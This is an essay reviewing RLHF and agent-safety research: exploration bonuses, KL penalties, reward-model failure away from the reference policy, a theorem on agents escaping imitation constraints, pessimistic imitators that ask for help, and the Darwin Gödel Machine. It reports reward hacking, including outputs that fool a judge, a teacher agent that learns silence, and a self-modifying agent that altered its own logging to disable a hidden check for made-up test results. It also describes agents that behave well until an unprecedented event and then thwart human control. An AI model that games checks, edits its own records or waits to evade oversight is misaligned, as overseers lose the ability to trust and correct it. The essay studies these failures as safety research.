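Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under the usual KL penalty this bonus leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. The derivation above shows why. The best penalized score is β ln Z, and every reward model that leads to a given policy p has the form

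β ln(p/q) + c

for some constant c. Putting this into Z gives a bonus of exactly c, whatever the policy is. The reward model can therefore collect the bonus by raising all its scores equally, which changes neither the comparisons nor the policy.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If their scores are 0 and 2.2, the best policy chooses each response half the time and the bonus is 0.59. Raising both scores by 1 increases the bonus to 1.59 but doesn't change the best policy.

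Li and colleagues also give an intuitive explanation. The penalty keeps the best policy near the reference, so the easiest way to raise its score is to raise the rewards of responses the reference already favours.

Related penalties make things worse by turning the exploration bonus into a second penalty for leaving the reference. If the penalty is the KL divergence measured in the other direction, from the reference to the new policy, the bonus becomes the average of ln(p/q) over the reference's own responses. That average is zero when the two policies are identical and negative otherwise. Li and colleagues proved that other penalties in the same family, including one based on the Hellinger distance, have the same effect.

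### Pushing down familiar responses

They propose a test for whether such a bonus is optimistic. Let s be a response's probability under the mixture of policies that have generated the data so far. The bonus passes if

∂/∂s (∂bonus/∂p) < 0

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus raises a response's probability. The condition requires this effect to be stronger for responses that earlier policies rarely produced. Since s is hard to calculate, Li and colleagues use the reference probability q instead.

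Their correction, the General Exploratory Bonus, adds a term that offsets the pull of the reference. Under the usual KL penalty, its simplest version is

bonus = −sum of q × p

The push on each response is −q, where q is its reference probability. A response with a reference probability of 0.3 gets a downward push of 0.3, while a one-in-a-million response gets almost none, so probability moves from familiar responses to rare ones. Other versions replace −p with another decreasing function of p, such as 1/p. In training, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, to avoid making preferred responses less likely.

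They tested three versions over three rounds of training. A separate reward model stood in for the human judges. In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model on 12,000 mathematics problems, after removing about 5,000 that it could already solve within two attempts. A program checked those answers. These are the results under the usual KL penalty:

| Measure | No bonus | Range for the three corrected bonuses |
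|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original Mistral model | 78.4% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Win rate against the original Llama model | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test on other prompts (Llama) | 25.7% | 24.9–28.3% |
| Mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts (Qwen) | 56.9% | 61.9–62.8% |

Training with the uncorrected bonus gave exactly the same result as training without a bonus on both win rates, as the proof implies. Earlier methods sometimes beat training without a bonus because they used approximations that in practice made familiar responses less likely. So the proof casts more doubt on the justification for those methods than on whether they work.

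The corrected bonus helped most on the hard mathematics problems, where the reference policy rarely produced the right answers. In the main experiment, the policies produced more responses that were improbable under the reference, but the number of distinct word sequences hardly changed. Performance was stable when the bonus term was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main training loss, and got worse above that.

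In RLHF, people usually train the first reward model on responses from the reference policy. A bonus for responses that the reference policy rarely generates therefore also favors responses on which the reward model has little data, which is close to the worst case for a learned safeguard.

### Reward models away from the reference

Several experiments measure how reward models fail there. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. A smaller reward model, trained on the gold model's comparisons, supplied the reward, so the researchers could check its scores against the gold model's at any point.

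As the policy moved away from the reference, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better of two new summaries fell towards 50 per cent, or chance. The smaller model's scores kept rising while the gold scores collapsed. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and β = 0.01, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7 per cent to a peak of 55.8 per cent, then fell to 21.0 per cent by the end.

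Ono and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, β. With β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed. Much stronger penalties kept the policy close to the reference but limited how much it could improve. A designer who adds an exploration bonus faces this trade-off too. A β large enough to keep the reward model reliable may also cancel the exploration, but if β is small enough for the bonus to work, the policy may go where the reward model's scores are close to guesses. Pursuing reward was enough to take the policy there in these runs, which had no exploration bonus.

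A KL penalty applies equally to all departures from the reference policy, including those the reward model can score accurately. Ono and colleagues tried a more selective method. For each summary, they calculated how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the summary's score across the group's average. Summaries that needed only a small change counted for less in training, and the most fragile could count in the opposite direction. With β = 0.01, the final win rate rose from 21.0 to 60.0 per cent. With β = 0.001, the gold score still collapsed, so the method did not replace the penalty.

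How much the penalty matters depends on what supplies the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of checker. One was a fixed rule that compared the answer with the correct one. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. This table shows accuracy on test problems:

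| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty only held the models back, but with the judge, removing it cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues saw models produce strings of brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge mistakenly scored highly. The larger model's result comes from a single run, but the drop is too big to dismiss as chance.

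The gradient penalty in the last row discourages policies whose reward would change sharply with a small change in their weights. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward is often wrong at such sharp peaks. Their method lets the policy move far from the reference policy, but they warn that it could also favour a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong.

### Stable safety scores on checkable tasks

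If moving away from the reference policy always damaged safety training, the damage should also appear when models train on mathematics and code. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for this damage in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested 15 kinds of behaviour before and after training, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, flattering the user and accepting shutdown.

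Reinforcement learning changed the models little. In a statistical test, 47 of 60 combinations of model and measure stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting level, ten were unclear, and three shifted. The average change was 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 points after ordinary training on worked solutions. All three shifts occurred in the same Llama model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts.

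This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably wear away safety training. It is weaker evidence about exploration bonuses, because Elcock and colleagues used none and kept a KL penalty with β = 0.005 and a fixed reference policy. They ran each setting once, and each of the 60 results averages the mathematics and coding runs, so opposite shifts could partly cancel.

The penalty may have contributed to the stability. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to the training on worked solutions, the average change across a finer set of measures fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with β = 0.5. The penalty undid some improvements as well as some damage, as expected, since it only measures distance from the reference.

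But a small penalty can't be the whole explanation, since Ono and colleagues' policy declined with a β twice as large. Their reward came from a learned model that the policy could exploit, whereas a program checked the answers to Elcock and colleagues' mathematics and coding tasks. Their runs were also much longer, at 2,000 steps compared with 150 to 200. The two values of β also aren't strictly comparable, because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

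### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that two large models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, were trained without it, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. Their results suggest a reason to drop the penalty when a fixed rule supplies the reward, since the penalty can slow learning and the rule is hard to fool.

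Even with such a rule, dropping the penalty doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues dropped it while training a model on mathematics problems, the model earned more reward in training but did slightly worse on tests. Average accuracy on a single attempt fell from 26.6 to 25.8 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 71.4 to 70.1 per cent. With their reshaped reference policy, the figures were 28.4 and 72.9 per cent. These differences are small, and on some tests no larger than the variation between runs.

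When β is zero, the model isn't penalized for departing from the reference policy. In theory, any bonus that gives a novel response the highest total reward is enough to make the model eventually produce only that response. In practice, the model starts from the reference policy and changes in small steps, so a short training run may not move it far.

Other developers keep the penalty but reset the reference, replacing it with the current policy every few hundred steps. Each stage then starts from where the last one ended. If every stage reaches its best policy and the rewards stay the same, the policy after k stages is proportional to

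q × exp(S/β) × exp(S/β) × … = q × exp(kS/β)

which is the best policy for a single stage with a penalty of β/k. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.138 makes a novel response only about four times as likely relative to a familiar one in each stage. After ten stages the factor is 4^10, or about a million, and a one-in-a-million response has caught up. Someone who checked only the KL divergence within each stage would see a series of modest changes.

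Resets also make the effects of a bonus permanent. Suppose a bonus of 1.38 has made the novel response as common as the familiar one, and then fades to zero as the response stops being new. If both responses earn the same task reward, the best policy under a fixed reference returns the novel response to a probability of one in a million. If the reference was reset before the bonus faded, the new reference gives the response a probability of one half, and the best policy keeps it there.

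The experiments on resets are more encouraging than this arithmetic. On the Reddit task, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, as judged by a gold reward model. Weakening a fixed penalty did not achieve the same result, although under the formula it should have. In each stage, the reward model's errors fell once the reward had levelled off, which suggests that the policy was settling where the reward model was more accurate. On a set of general instructions, however, resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference for two of three model sizes. The researchers measured the quality of the responses but did not measure their safety.

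### Can fresh labels keep up?

Supporters of exploration can reply that people test new responses in each round of RLHF, just as engineers can label each new room the delivery robot enters. A bonus lets people see unfamiliar responses sooner, and resetting the reference policy is less worrying if people also label new responses each time.

Some evidence supports updating the reward model. When Ono and colleagues retrained theirs during the run to match what the policy was now writing, the final win rate rose from 21.0 to 57.6 per cent. That was a single run, and they do not report collecting new human labels for the retraining, so the result doesn't show how much new labels would add.

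Fresh labels work only if the dangerous responses are in the sample. If labellers compare 10,000 pairs in a round, they see 20,000 responses and have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million response. A model that answers 100 million questions would give that response about 100 times. If a bonus made it a thousand times more common, labellers would see about 20 examples in a round. This is the best argument for exploring before release.

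The labels also have to arrive in time. Ono and colleagues' policy gained and then lost most of its improvement within one training run, so labels collected only at the end would have been too late to prevent the decline. More frequent labelling would help, but Ackermann and colleagues note that it can be expensive, which is one reason developers rely on a KL penalty instead.

Labellers may misjudge unfamiliar responses too. A person can prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong, and a model used in place of human labellers, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, may have little data on the responses that the bonus encourages. The new reward model would then learn the mistakes in that model's labels, and the next round of training would treat those responses as tested.

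Even a quick, accurate label can't undo harm. If an agent runs a command that deletes a real database, labelling the command as bad doesn't bring back the data.

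## When the reference policy fails to constrain: a theorem and a silent teacher

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to a reference policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate people, or a system with a long record, that the designers trust. Designers use a model because people can't state a probability for every action they might take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using an imitation in place of the trusted original can remove most of the penalty's protection. Two of them, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, had also worked on the theorem about agents that try everything.

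### Close to the imitator, far from the person

They begin with a coin. Suppose that a trusted person always lays a coin tails up. An imitator gives heads a probability of 1 per cent, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The KL divergences are:

- from the person to the imitator: ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats
- from the agent to the imitator: 0
- from the agent to the person: infinite, because the agent sometimes shows heads and the person never does

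This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. The coin example still works if the imitator's probability of heads is one in a million.

Even a well-trained imitator can give some probability to actions the person never takes. Training it to predict the person's actions reduces the divergence from the person to the imitator. This heavily penalises treating something the person does as impossible, but barely penalises giving a little probability to something the person never does. A careful predictor should also leave some probability for events it hasn't seen. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating such probabilities, gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n tails in a row, which is 1 per cent after 98.

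In a familiar situation, more data shrink this doubt. In a situation that nobody has recorded, there are no data to shrink it.

### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that uses every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

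An event is any condition on the history so far, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House." It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that recognizes it.

Suppose an unprecedented event happens. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any target below the best achievable expected score, some policy beats the target while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below Δ bits. Δ is the sum of four program lengths:

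- the code that computes the score
- the code that recognizes the event
- the code for a number that fixes the target
- a constant for the search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements

The bound doesn't include the trusted person's behaviour. The divergence covers everything the agent does from then until a fixed end point, which the designers can set as far ahead as they like.

### The proof

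1. Take any program ν that the imitator considers. Build a partner, ν′, that behaves exactly like ν until the event, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it.
2. The partner is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Until the event, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
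4. Every program has a partner, and the weights of all the programs add up to 1. When the event happens, the partners therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. From then on, all the partners predict the same high-scoring policy, π*. So for any sequence of actions,

imitator's probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π*'s probability

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln(π*'s probability / imitator's probability) ≤ Δ × ln 2

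The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side when π* chooses the actions, so it is at most Δ ln 2 nats, or Δ bits.

If Δ is 30, the partners hold about a billionth of the weight, and the divergence is at most 30 × 0.693 = 20.8 nats. The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying by it. This makes no difference in base 2, where log 2 is 1. With natural logarithms, the printed bound would be 43.3 nats, which is still valid but about twice the bound the proof gives.

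This penalty doesn't grow with time. In the earlier example of two 500-token answers, the gap in probability between them widened with every token. Here the agent incurs most of the penalty at the start, because its first few unusual actions shift the imitator's weight towards the partners, which predict more such actions. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, 20.8 nats reduce the reward by 2.08. A new behaviour that added 0.01 to the reward per step would make up for that in 208 steps.

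Thirty bits is optimistic, since it is less than four characters of ordinary computer code. A thousand bits, or 125 characters, would mean a penalty of 693 nats. That would stop an agent that writes one short answer, but an agent that writes a million tokens could spread the penalty out to less than a thousandth of a nat per token.

The number that fixes the target also takes some bits to write down. It is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history, and that probability shrinks as the history gets longer. If it is around 2^(−1,000,000), writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits, and bringing the target within 0.1 per cent of the best score takes about ten more. Cohen and colleagues note that designers of such a policy can choose the target to keep this number simple, though this lowers the score somewhat.

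The theorem is worrying only if a near-maximal score is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent in the real world that could get the highest reward forever by thwarting human control and setting the reward itself. A loose constraint does much less harm when the reward comes from a fixed rule that the agent can't tamper with.

### Why more data barely help

In the theorem, training the imitator on more data affects how tightly it constrains the agent only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. For example, a baby's second month is full of simple events that are new to the baby, while the simplest new event in an adult's last month takes longer to describe.

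But simple new events never run out. Cohen and colleagues consider events of the form "it is now step T." Most numbers near a billion take about 30 bits to describe, but a billion itself takes fewer, and there is always another easily described number ahead. They show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

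An agent with a lifetime limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can also wait. It adds nothing to the divergence while it copies the imitator, so it can behave impeccably until a suitable event and then use the whole allowance. Nobody could predict the change from its good behaviour before the event.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent could move 10 per cent of its probability to an action that the reference never takes, which a KL limit would at least rule out. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

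In this argument, the danger comes from an optimizer that searches for the policy with a one-in-a-billion weight and amplifies it, not from the imitator by itself. Someone who sampled the imitator's actions after the event would see that policy about once in a billion tries. In a separate paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten human survival.

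### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Solomonoff induction would require unlimited computation, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. Another model scored how positive the tone of each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

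The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not find a weight that worked. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-scoring strategy, or the penalty prevented it from learning at all. They then designed the agent's network so that the total KL divergence for a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are short, so more of them fit into the conversation. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 32 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. Over 256 tokens, ordinary exchanges earn a total of 7.2 and silent ones earn 16.

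With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, after which staying silent used little more. It also used some to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough to change the spacing and was only moderately successful at staying silent, though it used almost the whole allowance trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts:

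| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The judge was a weak model by current standards, but these margins are wide, and anyone can see the silence in the transcripts.

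Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from human teachers than from the model of them. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student apologizing for being a bother. This reasoning is sound for an agent that always falls silent. If an agent did so in only half its conversations, human teachers would have to do so in fewer than about one in two billion for the divergence to reach 10 nats. The argument is therefore weaker for the 10-nat agent, which was not consistently silent.

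The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total divergence allowed. This halved the average per token, but the teacher was still silent about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch behavior, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. Over 512 tokens, an average of only 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats, a total that made the teacher fall silent.

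The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. But it leaves out a premise of the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, the high-scoring policy is simple because "maximize the score" is a short instruction. In the experiment, silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The experiment also didn't vary how novel the situation was, so it doesn't show that an unprecedented event weakens the constraint. It consisted of seven training runs on one task, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

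### What a novelty bonus could add

The theorem requires only an unprecedented event, not an exploration bonus, and such events occur as time passes. An agent that earns extra reward for novelty has a reason to cause such an event instead of waiting for one, but this connection to bonuses is an inference that the experiment with the teacher did not test.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy imitates a human courier who never opened a certain door. At the door, the reference policy gives "open" a probability of one in a thousand and "walk past" nearly all the rest. With β = 0.1, a first-visit bonus of 1 would make the best penalized policy about 22 times as likely to open the door as to walk past. Beyond the door, the reference policy has no data on what the courier would do, and a simple high-scoring policy may incur only a small penalty.

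The penalty and the bonus may not cancel out, because the penalty is weak where the imitator has no data. If the imitator's data and the agent's cover the same situations, the bonus will also be largest in the situations the penalty constrains least.

Two things limit this effect. As with the robot's cost predictor, the event must be new to the imitator as well as to the agent. And an agent with a long enough future gains little from the bonus, since a simple unprecedented event will happen anyway. The bonus matters most for an agent that works in short episodes, where waiting for such an event rarely works.

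The opposite approach is to make the agent avoid causing such events. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that considers the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief. It then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best. For any event in a class the designers choose beforehand, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause the event unless a mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to describe the particular event they fear. Cohen and Hutter started from an optimistic agent, which assumes the best case in order to explore, and reversed the idea to discourage novelty. Like Mentee, their agent relies on a mentor to explore.

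### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator for the reference policy, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced. It keeps only the leading models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. A model is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models at least as probable as itself, so a smaller α lets in more models.

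Suppose that two models remain:

| | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person to choose.

An ordinary imitator averages its models, so it gives an action some probability if any one of them does. The pessimistic imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns, which is zero if even one of them assigns zero. As long as the true model of the person is among the leading ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. In the coin example, the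 imitator would give heads a probability of zero, so no agent with a finite divergence from it could ever show heads.

Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do."

The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. In the braking example, even the best match to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. An agent that always chose for itself would use up a 20-nat allowance in about 90 such decisions.

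### How often would it ask?

Let w be the starting weight of the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that this model stays among the leading ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore gives 99 per cent. They also proved that the expected total, over all time, of

(probability of asking)³

is at most A × (24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions.

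A finite total means that questions become rare, but they may never stop. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and keep asking forever. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving the true model's starting weight makes the bound about 16 times as large.

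The same paper includes a simulation that went far better than the bound. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions on average, or roughly 4 per cent of the client requests, and no client quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this setup would be around 10^50, although a run of that length can't produce a total above 32,768. The guarantee is therefore almost no help in predicting how often the imitator would ask in practice, and a simulation this simple isn't much of a guide to harder tasks either.

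In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post that presented the method, researchers argued about how many questions the imitator would need to ask. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined N models of a person, of which one is right, and N risky decisions. In each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. That model is usually wrong, but in one decision it is the right one, and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, which could mean a thousand questions for a thousand models.

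Cohen agreed with the example but thought it unrealistic. He argued that most wrong models make mistakes early, so the first data might eliminate half of them at a time, and 20 halvings would be enough to eliminate a million. Christiano was more worried about models that predict perfectly until a chosen moment, like the partners in the theorem's proof. If the true model took 100 bits more to describe than such a model, the number of questions could be too large to be workable. Cohen expected the true model to be the simpler one, since a model that switches has to compute the true predictions and also when to depart from them. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, and they did not settle the question.

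Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, any agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor tend to zero.

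Progress can still be very slow. The later guarantee by Plaut and colleagues, for agents that also have to earn reward, limits the total shortfall to a quantity that grows as

(number of steps)^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n = 10, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 2^22, or about four million, times as many steps.

Cohen and colleagues could not test their repair, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble of models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers every plausible account of the person's behavior. The ensembles that were overconfident between clusters of data did not cover every plausible account of their data. The guarantee also assumes that one of the imitator's models matches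 the person exactly, and designers have to guess w to choose α. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes the related approach of searching for cautious but plausible hypotheses, and it also leaves open how to turn this into a practical safeguard.

Even a perfect version of this method would limit what an agent could do. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that normal behaviour may extend to new situations about as well as reward does. The first reader disagreed, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, since they expect their method to allow performance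 somewhat beyond human level, but not the best that an AI could achieve. A pessimistic imitator would stop and ask a person for help on the steps where an AI could contribute most, and the person might not know the answer.

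## Open-ended agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine and free exploration

A pessimistic imitator confines an agent to what a person might have done. Research on open-endedness aims for the opposite, systems that keep producing things nobody anticipated. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing results that are new to an observer and the observer can learn from. The results might be scientific discoveries, game worlds or computer programs.

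Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version. Let L(t, v) be an observer's expected error in predicting the result at time v after watching the system until time t. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later time u, there is a still later time v at which L(t, v) > L(t, u).
- Learnability: for any times t < s < v, L(s, v) < L(t, v).

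Biology research is novel because a biologist who stopped reading journals in 1950 would find the papers of 1980 harder to predict than those of 1960. It is also learnable, because a biologist who kept reading until 1970 would make better guesses about 1980. Television static is neither novel nor learnable, because later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and watching for a year instead of an hour doesn't help predict them.

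### An archive of programs that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. Their system then repeats four steps:

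1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second language model reads a log of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language models stay the same throughout, so only the program around them evolves.

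The exploration bonus is in the first step. Each agent has a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor rises with the agent's test score, from 0.007 at a score of 0 to 0.5 at a score of 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus. Like β/√n, it is based on a count, but it counts an agent's children instead of visits to a state, and it multiplies the score factor instead of adding to it.

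Suppose the archive holds two agents:

| | Score | Working children | Score factor | Novelty factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Agent B | 30% | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 54% |

On scores alone, the system would choose A 81 per cent of the time. With the novelty factor, it chooses B slightly more often than A. Once B has one working child, B's weight halves and A's chance of being chosen rises to 63 per cent.

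So "novel" here means "seldom built upon". Two agents with the same number of working children get the same bonus, however unusual their code is. Children that can no longer edit code don't count, and about half of all new agents couldn't. An agent whose children all lose this ability therefore keeps its full bonus, much as a noisy television does.

### What the search gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported bugs in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. These figures are dated because they come from language models of 2024 and early 2025.

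The agents had given themselves finer editing tools. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best SWE-bench agent, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19.0 per cent for the original agent with the same model. The improvement therefore carried over to another model. On Polyglot, though, the gain was only about one percentage point with either of two other models.

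They also compared the full system with simpler versions, using the smaller sets of tasks on which the search itself relied:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Exploration seems to have helped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the top-scoring agent would have abandoned them. But that greedy search removes both the novelty factor and the random choice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the novelty factor contributed. A fairer test would keep the random choice and remove only the novelty factor.

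The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. Part of that difference is probably because picking the best of many agents on so few tasks favours agents that were lucky on them.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a safety problem. In very long conversations, the language model sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. The researchers built a check for these made-up results, used it to score the agents out of 2, and hid its code from them.

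After 150 rounds, the best genuine attempt, agent 96, scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 without solving the problem. It had violated its instructions by changing how it recorded its own activity, so the check could no longer detect the problem.

The incentive to disable the check came from the score, which was higher for the agent that disabled it than for the one that made real progress. This would have been true even in a search with no novelty factor. The novelty factor depends only on how many children the parent has, so it doesn't reward unusual changes.

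The novelty factor may still have affected where the search looked. Agent 114 was only two changes away from the original agent, and if the numbers follow the order of creation, the system had already made more than a hundred others. A greedy search might never have gone back to such an early version. But choosing parents at random would also have led back to early versions, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment without the novelty factor. The evidence points to the score as the main cause, though novelty may have contributed.

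Fixed rules were hard to fool in mathematics training, where the model can't change the answer key. The check for invented results was also a fixed rule, but it relied on the agent's own records, and the agent could rewrite the code that produced them.

People caught the problem because the archive stores every change and its ancestry. The agents also worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. In the main experiment, the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests, so the researchers worried that agents might memorize answers, but they found none that did.

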